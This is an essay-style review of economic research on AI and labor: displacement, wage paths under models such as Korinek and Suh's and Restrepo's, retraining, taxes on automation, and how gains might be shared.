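Earlier transitions usually ended when other work appeared that paid as well as the lost work, though it often went to the displaced workers' children. AI could delay this by displacing people faster than they can move to other jobs, while leaving plenty of work that only people can do. Pay would then recover, though perhaps too late for many of those displaced. AI could also prevent it by becoming able to do nearly all work so cheaply that employers permanently needed less human labor. Better-paid work would then not appear, however long people waited.

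These two outcomes would be hard to tell apart at first, since pay falls and some people stop looking for work in both. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, attributes most of the disagreement among forecasters to different views on how fast AI will improve and spread, and how many jobs it will create. Fast adoption would make a transition harsher, and a lack of new jobs could keep it from ending.

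### Where could displaced workers go?

A power loom could weave but not dig coal or keep accounts, so most of the economy still needed people. AI can do parts of many jobs at once. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) ranked 356 American occupations by how much of their work AI is capable of doing. The most exposed quarter of workers numbered 37.1 million. Many of them may keep their jobs, since AI can also help people do their work.

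Manning and Aguirre's figures imply that about 108 million people work in the less exposed occupations. If a fifth of the most exposed workers, or 7.4 million people, lost their jobs, those occupations would have to grow by about 7 percent to employ them all. Employment outside white-collar work has grown by about 1.25 million jobs a year since April 2023, according to the Burning Glass Institute. At that pace, creating enough jobs would take about six years, or about fifteen if half of the most exposed workers lost theirs. These estimates are optimistic because young people and immigrants would also want those jobs.

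Higher spending could create jobs faster. If AI makes people richer, they will probably buy more care, hospitality and personal services. People may also buy more of whatever AI makes cheaper. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for health care, education and software is "almost limitless" but doubts that companies would sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. AI companies may also spend much of what they earn on more data centers.

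Customers or voters may want people to keep some jobs even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They calculate that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people do. But the preference for people may weaken as machines improve. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that anyone would keep sick children from better medical care because it lacked a human touch.

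Even if there are enough jobs, they may pay badly. Millions of former office workers competing for care and restaurant work would hold down wages there, as newcomers did in handloom weaving. Total employment could then recover years before the displaced workers' earnings did.

### Can people stay ahead on new tasks?

New kinds of work have often made up for lost jobs, and AI is already creating some, such as checking its output. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018. The firms increased employment by 23 percent because they used the machines to make new products rather than to cut staff. But they may have taken customers from competitors that then shrank, so the study doesn't show that total employment rose.

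Korinek and Suh give a reason to doubt that new tasks would protect workers from advanced AI. They treat every job as a bundle of small mental operations that never change. "Prompt engineering", for example, is a new job title for deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before chatbots. If AI can already perform each operation, it can do a new job as soon as the job appears.

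This is an assumption of their model rather than a finding, and real jobs don't always split so neatly. Tawil notes that a financial manager could have AI build a forecast but may still want an analyst to explain it and discuss the investment. The real disagreement is over whether AI can eventually do that too.

Workers are also at a disadvantage because new kinds of work can be slow to spread. By one count, such work became common only about two decades after the first mass-market personal computers, although another count shows a different pattern. If a new occupation takes ten years to employ a million people, AI developers have ten years to automate it. Earlier machines could not learn new work in this way, so new tasks seem the least dependable of the conditions that ended past transitions.

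### Would investment in computing raise wages?

In Allen's account of Britain, scarce capital held wages down until investment caught up. Investment could also raise wages in an economy with AI, as long as some tasks still needed people. If machines produce much more of everything else, the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

Korinek and Suh model this as a race between automation and capital. Automation pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers their pay, while new capital raises the demand for those tasks. If automation gets too far ahead, the remaining tasks no longer provide enough work for everyone. Some workers then compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

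In the long run, capital in their model grows at a rate $g$, which depends on how productive it is and how much people save. Suppose machines take over a fraction $a$ of the remaining human tasks each year, and that some tasks always remain. Then

$$\text{wage growth} = \begin{cases} a/(1-\sigma) & \text{if } a \le (1-\sigma)\,g \\ (g-a)/\sigma & \text{if } (1-\sigma)\,g < a \le g \\ 0 & \text{if } a > g \end{cases}$$

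where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set $\sigma$ at 0.5, and their other parameters make $g$ 18 percent a year. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2 percent. Wage growth is fastest when they take over 9 percent and slows to 6 percent a year when they take over 15. Above 18 percent, wages collapse and stay low.

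These thresholds depend on capital being extremely productive. Korinek and Suh assume that once machines can do almost everything, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. If it produced only 30 cents, wage growth would peak when machines took over 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and wages would collapse if they took over more than 8 percent.

The table shows their four simulations.

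| What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1 percent more of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow about 2 percent a year |
| Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Only the simulation with a long tail of hard tasks resembles a past transition in which pay fell and later recovered. If machines can do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that a collapse cuts wages by about 64 percent. The recovery begins from that low level around year 9, so wages would return to their starting level only some time after that.

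Korinek and Suh chose these speeds as illustrations, not forecasts. Workers in the basic model switch tasks instantly, so the nine years reflect only the time needed to build enough capital. Retraining and job searches would add to that time.

A computing boom can lower wages before it raises them. When AI first learns a task, there are too few suitable chips to do all of it, so employers keep many of their workers. Each new data center then replaces more of them, and wages fall. Once people no longer do that task, further investment raises the value of the work they still do, but only if enough of that work remains.

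Natural resources could change these results. In an extension of the model where minerals and similar resources receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to their lowest level after 25, even with slow automation. But AI could also speed up research, which would raise wages. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their model can't show which is stronger.

Restrepo is more optimistic about workers' pay, though not about their share of income. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep other work, such as crafts and hospitality, but its pay has a ceiling:

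$$\text{wage} \le \text{value of a unit of computing} \times \text{units needed to do the job}$$

If wages rose above that ceiling, employers would use machines instead. Output keeps growing while wages do not, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. But total wages never drop below their level before AGI, because workers could always cut themselves off from AI and produce what they did before.

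Korinek and Suh's workers have no such fallback because they depend on capital. By their figures, AI would make capital so valuable elsewhere that workers who wanted to go on as before would have to pay more to rent their old equipment than their output was worth. Restrepo's workers start with no computers or other capital, so they could go on as before without renting any. He acknowledges that his argument fails if people also need land or other scarce resources, although he expects AI to increase the supply of some of them. Real workers need capital, land and other scarce resources, which weakens his guarantee. It also covers only total earnings, so many people could still earn less.

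In Restrepo's model, wages never catch up with output, but workers as a group earn at least as much as before. The labor share can therefore fall permanently without a permanent fall in pay.

The path to that outcome depends on whether computing power or better algorithms are scarce. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually, and wages dip while workers move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but better algorithms are needed, a breakthrough can eliminate a task's jobs at once. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. That equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which suggests a gradual path. But the computing estimate dates from early 2023, and a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

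### Can adoption outrun retirement and retraining?

Many researchers expect AI to spread slowly enough for workers to adjust in the ordinary way. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that large economic effects will take decades. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists on average expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without changing the economy dramatically.

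The case for gradual adjustment is that AI may be able to do a task and still not be able to replace a worker. If AI makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred tasks and nobody can predict which, someone has to check all of its work. Companies also have to combine data from old systems and decide who is liable for errors, and licensing laws reserve some medical and legal work for people.

New companies could shorten this process. Factory owners were slow to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, but a new law firm that relies on AI from the start has no old routines to change. If it charges less, established firms may have to reorganize around AI too or lose clients. The main obstacle may then be the reliability of AI, which is improving, rather than the slowness of existing firms.

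Estimates in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) imply that only 2.7 percent of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 moved to unaffected work each year. Routine jobs were those that computers and industrial machines could most easily do. Retirement removes another 2.5 percent a year if careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. At those rates combined, and with no new entrants, an occupation would take about 13 years to lose half its workers. If AI halved the number of jobs sooner, people would have to leave faster than they did in the past. Some probably could, since those who keep their jobs have little reason to move.

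Even though that change was gradual, in Lehr and Restrepo's model the incomes of workers in routine jobs fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until 2025.

Retraining may help less than it did in earlier transitions. Tawil reports that technical and health courses have raised displaced workers' wages more reliably than courses in sales or social science. But many technical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI, which leaves health care as one of the safer fields to retrain in.

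### Are office workers better placed than weavers were?

The workers most exposed to AI often have advantages that hand weavers lacked. Manning and Aguirre scored occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, based on savings, age, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, and how many jobs there are where they live. Of the 37.1 million most exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the study, were in occupations that scored in the bottom quarter. Most of them did clerical and administrative work. The group's share of the local workforce was highest in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West.

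These scores are a useful guide to who would suffer most if AI displaced a few people at a time, but they are less useful if AI affects many occupations at once. Manning and Aguirre measure how well skills transfer using official projections of which occupations will grow, and such a broad change could make those projections wrong. A paralegal's skills may suit a job in insurance claims, for example, but AI could be reducing the number of those jobs too.

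Living in a big city may also help less than it used to. A study of plant closings cited by Manning and Aguirre found that displaced workers in denser areas were more likely to find another job in the same occupation. An accountant in Chicago can apply to thousands of employers, but that advantage mostly disappears if they all use AI to do the accounts. The accountant would then be in a similar position to a weaver in Lancashire, who was surrounded by other weavers looking for work.

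Researchers disagree about whether education protects displaced workers. Braga (2018) found that displaced Americans with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages and high school dropouts only 3 percent, perhaps because the graduates' training was worth more to their old employers than to new ones. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues (2024) found smaller losses among people with more education. The kinds of jobs people moved to may help explain the difference. Neffke and colleagues (2024) found that people who moved to higher-skilled jobs recovered within seven years, while those who moved to lower-skilled jobs never did. If AI takes over professionals' jobs, they may have few higher-skilled jobs to move to.

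Savings reduce hardship but do not seem to help earnings recover faster. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer for work, but they did not find noticeably better-paid jobs. A software engineer with savings could therefore avoid the poverty that weavers suffered and still never regain her old salary.

### What if AI does the junior work?

Many professionals learn by doing simpler versions of the work they will do later. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating this junior work can make an economy poorer in the long run, even if all markets work perfectly.

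Suppose a junior lawyer earns $40,000 a year in the first half of her career and $100,000 in the second. A machine then lowers junior pay by $10,000 and raises senior pay by the same amount, because senior lawyers now have cheaper help. Average pay over the career is unchanged, but more of it comes later. People prefer to be paid sooner, so some choose work that needs no experience. The economy then has fewer senior lawyers and produces less.

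This result requires the machine to be only slightly cheaper than junior workers. If it is much cheaper, the gain in output outweighs the loss of experienced people. Asriyan and colleagues also assume that people can learn senior work only by doing junior work, and that machines cannot do senior work.

The evidence comes from the use of robots in American industries. In industries where robots mostly did junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce got older, and pay rose more steeply with age. In the model, fitted to the American economy, robots raised total output, but so many people left the labor force that almost all of the resulting GDP growth was lost.

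AI may save much more money than those robots did, which would make a loss of output less likely. It may also learn to do senior work, which would make a shortage of experienced people matter less to employers. But if AI does junior work well and senior work badly for a decade or two, employers would hire few beginners while experienced workers earned more than ever, and the resulting shortage could go unnoticed until those workers retired.

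### When would slowing automation help?

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds that companies automate too fast when displaced workers take a long time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow enough until then. A company weighs the cost of a machine against future profits, but does not consider that displaced workers need money most in the first years, before they find better jobs. Delaying some automation gives them more income in those years. If workers could move instantly or borrow freely, this reason for delay would disappear.

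Beraja and Zorzi calculate from American wage data since 1980 that automation would take 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and that 22 years would be better. Their best policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers and later generations lose slightly, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent. An earlier version of *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put the overall gain at 4 percent, so the case for slowing automation seems stronger than any estimate of how much it would help.

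Lehr and Restrepo also favor a temporary tax on automation. For routine jobs, they calculate an optimal rate of 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 on the fastest schedule. But they find no gain from slowing technological progress. A modest tax raises government revenue and mostly prevents automation that was barely worth doing, while slower progress would also delay the most valuable uses without raising any revenue.

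Both studies assume that unaffected occupations exist and that the government cannot fully compensate displaced workers. Neither estimates how to respond to a technology that transforms many occupations within five years. More people would need help at once, which strengthens the case for delay, but nobody has shown how much delay would be best. Delay would also need to be accompanied by measures such as retraining. *Too fast to adjust* finds that expanding retraining allows faster adoption, because fewer people give up while waiting for a training place.

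If demand for labor is falling permanently, slowing automation means giving up a great deal of output. In Korinek and Suh's simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, a government that cared only about wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have had. Letting automation continue while taxing and sharing the extra output would leave people better off than protecting their wages, provided the government actually shared it.

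### Who decides how the gains are shared?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that neither Britain's long wait nor its end was inevitable. In their account, workers began to share more widely in the gains from about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks, voting rights expanded, and unions gained the power to negotiate. They think AI developers have a similar choice. AI could give people better information for solving problems and making decisions, or companies could use it mainly to replace and monitor them. Closer monitoring would also weaken workers' bargaining power.

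Companies can influence what AI does, and a nurse who can diagnose more illnesses with its help may become more valuable. But we can't tell from history how much of the recovery came from such choices, because workers gained new tasks, the vote and stronger unions in the same decades that productivity grew faster. Competition also matters, since a developer that builds tools to help workers can lose customers to one that offers to replace workers. Whether AI helps or replaces workers may therefore depend more on taxes and laws than on any one company's preferences.

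Workers today have far more political power than the weavers did. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models a country where workers are the majority and vote for their own interests. In the model, they tax capital more heavily than labor and use the difference to pay themselves an income.

Real governments have been less generous. Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports could vote, but most never regained their earnings. They were a small minority living in a few places. AI could affect many more people, including well-connected professionals, so governments may respond more strongly. Governments also already have unemployment insurance and pensions, which would cushion the first losses but were not designed to replace wages for decades.

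Unions may lose power just when workers need it. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but would barely be affected if they stopped once AI did all the essential work. A strike would then achieve very little. People could still vote for a share of the income from computing, and he suggests either taxing the owners of computing power to pay everyone an income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Workers could win either policy more easily while employers still depended on them.
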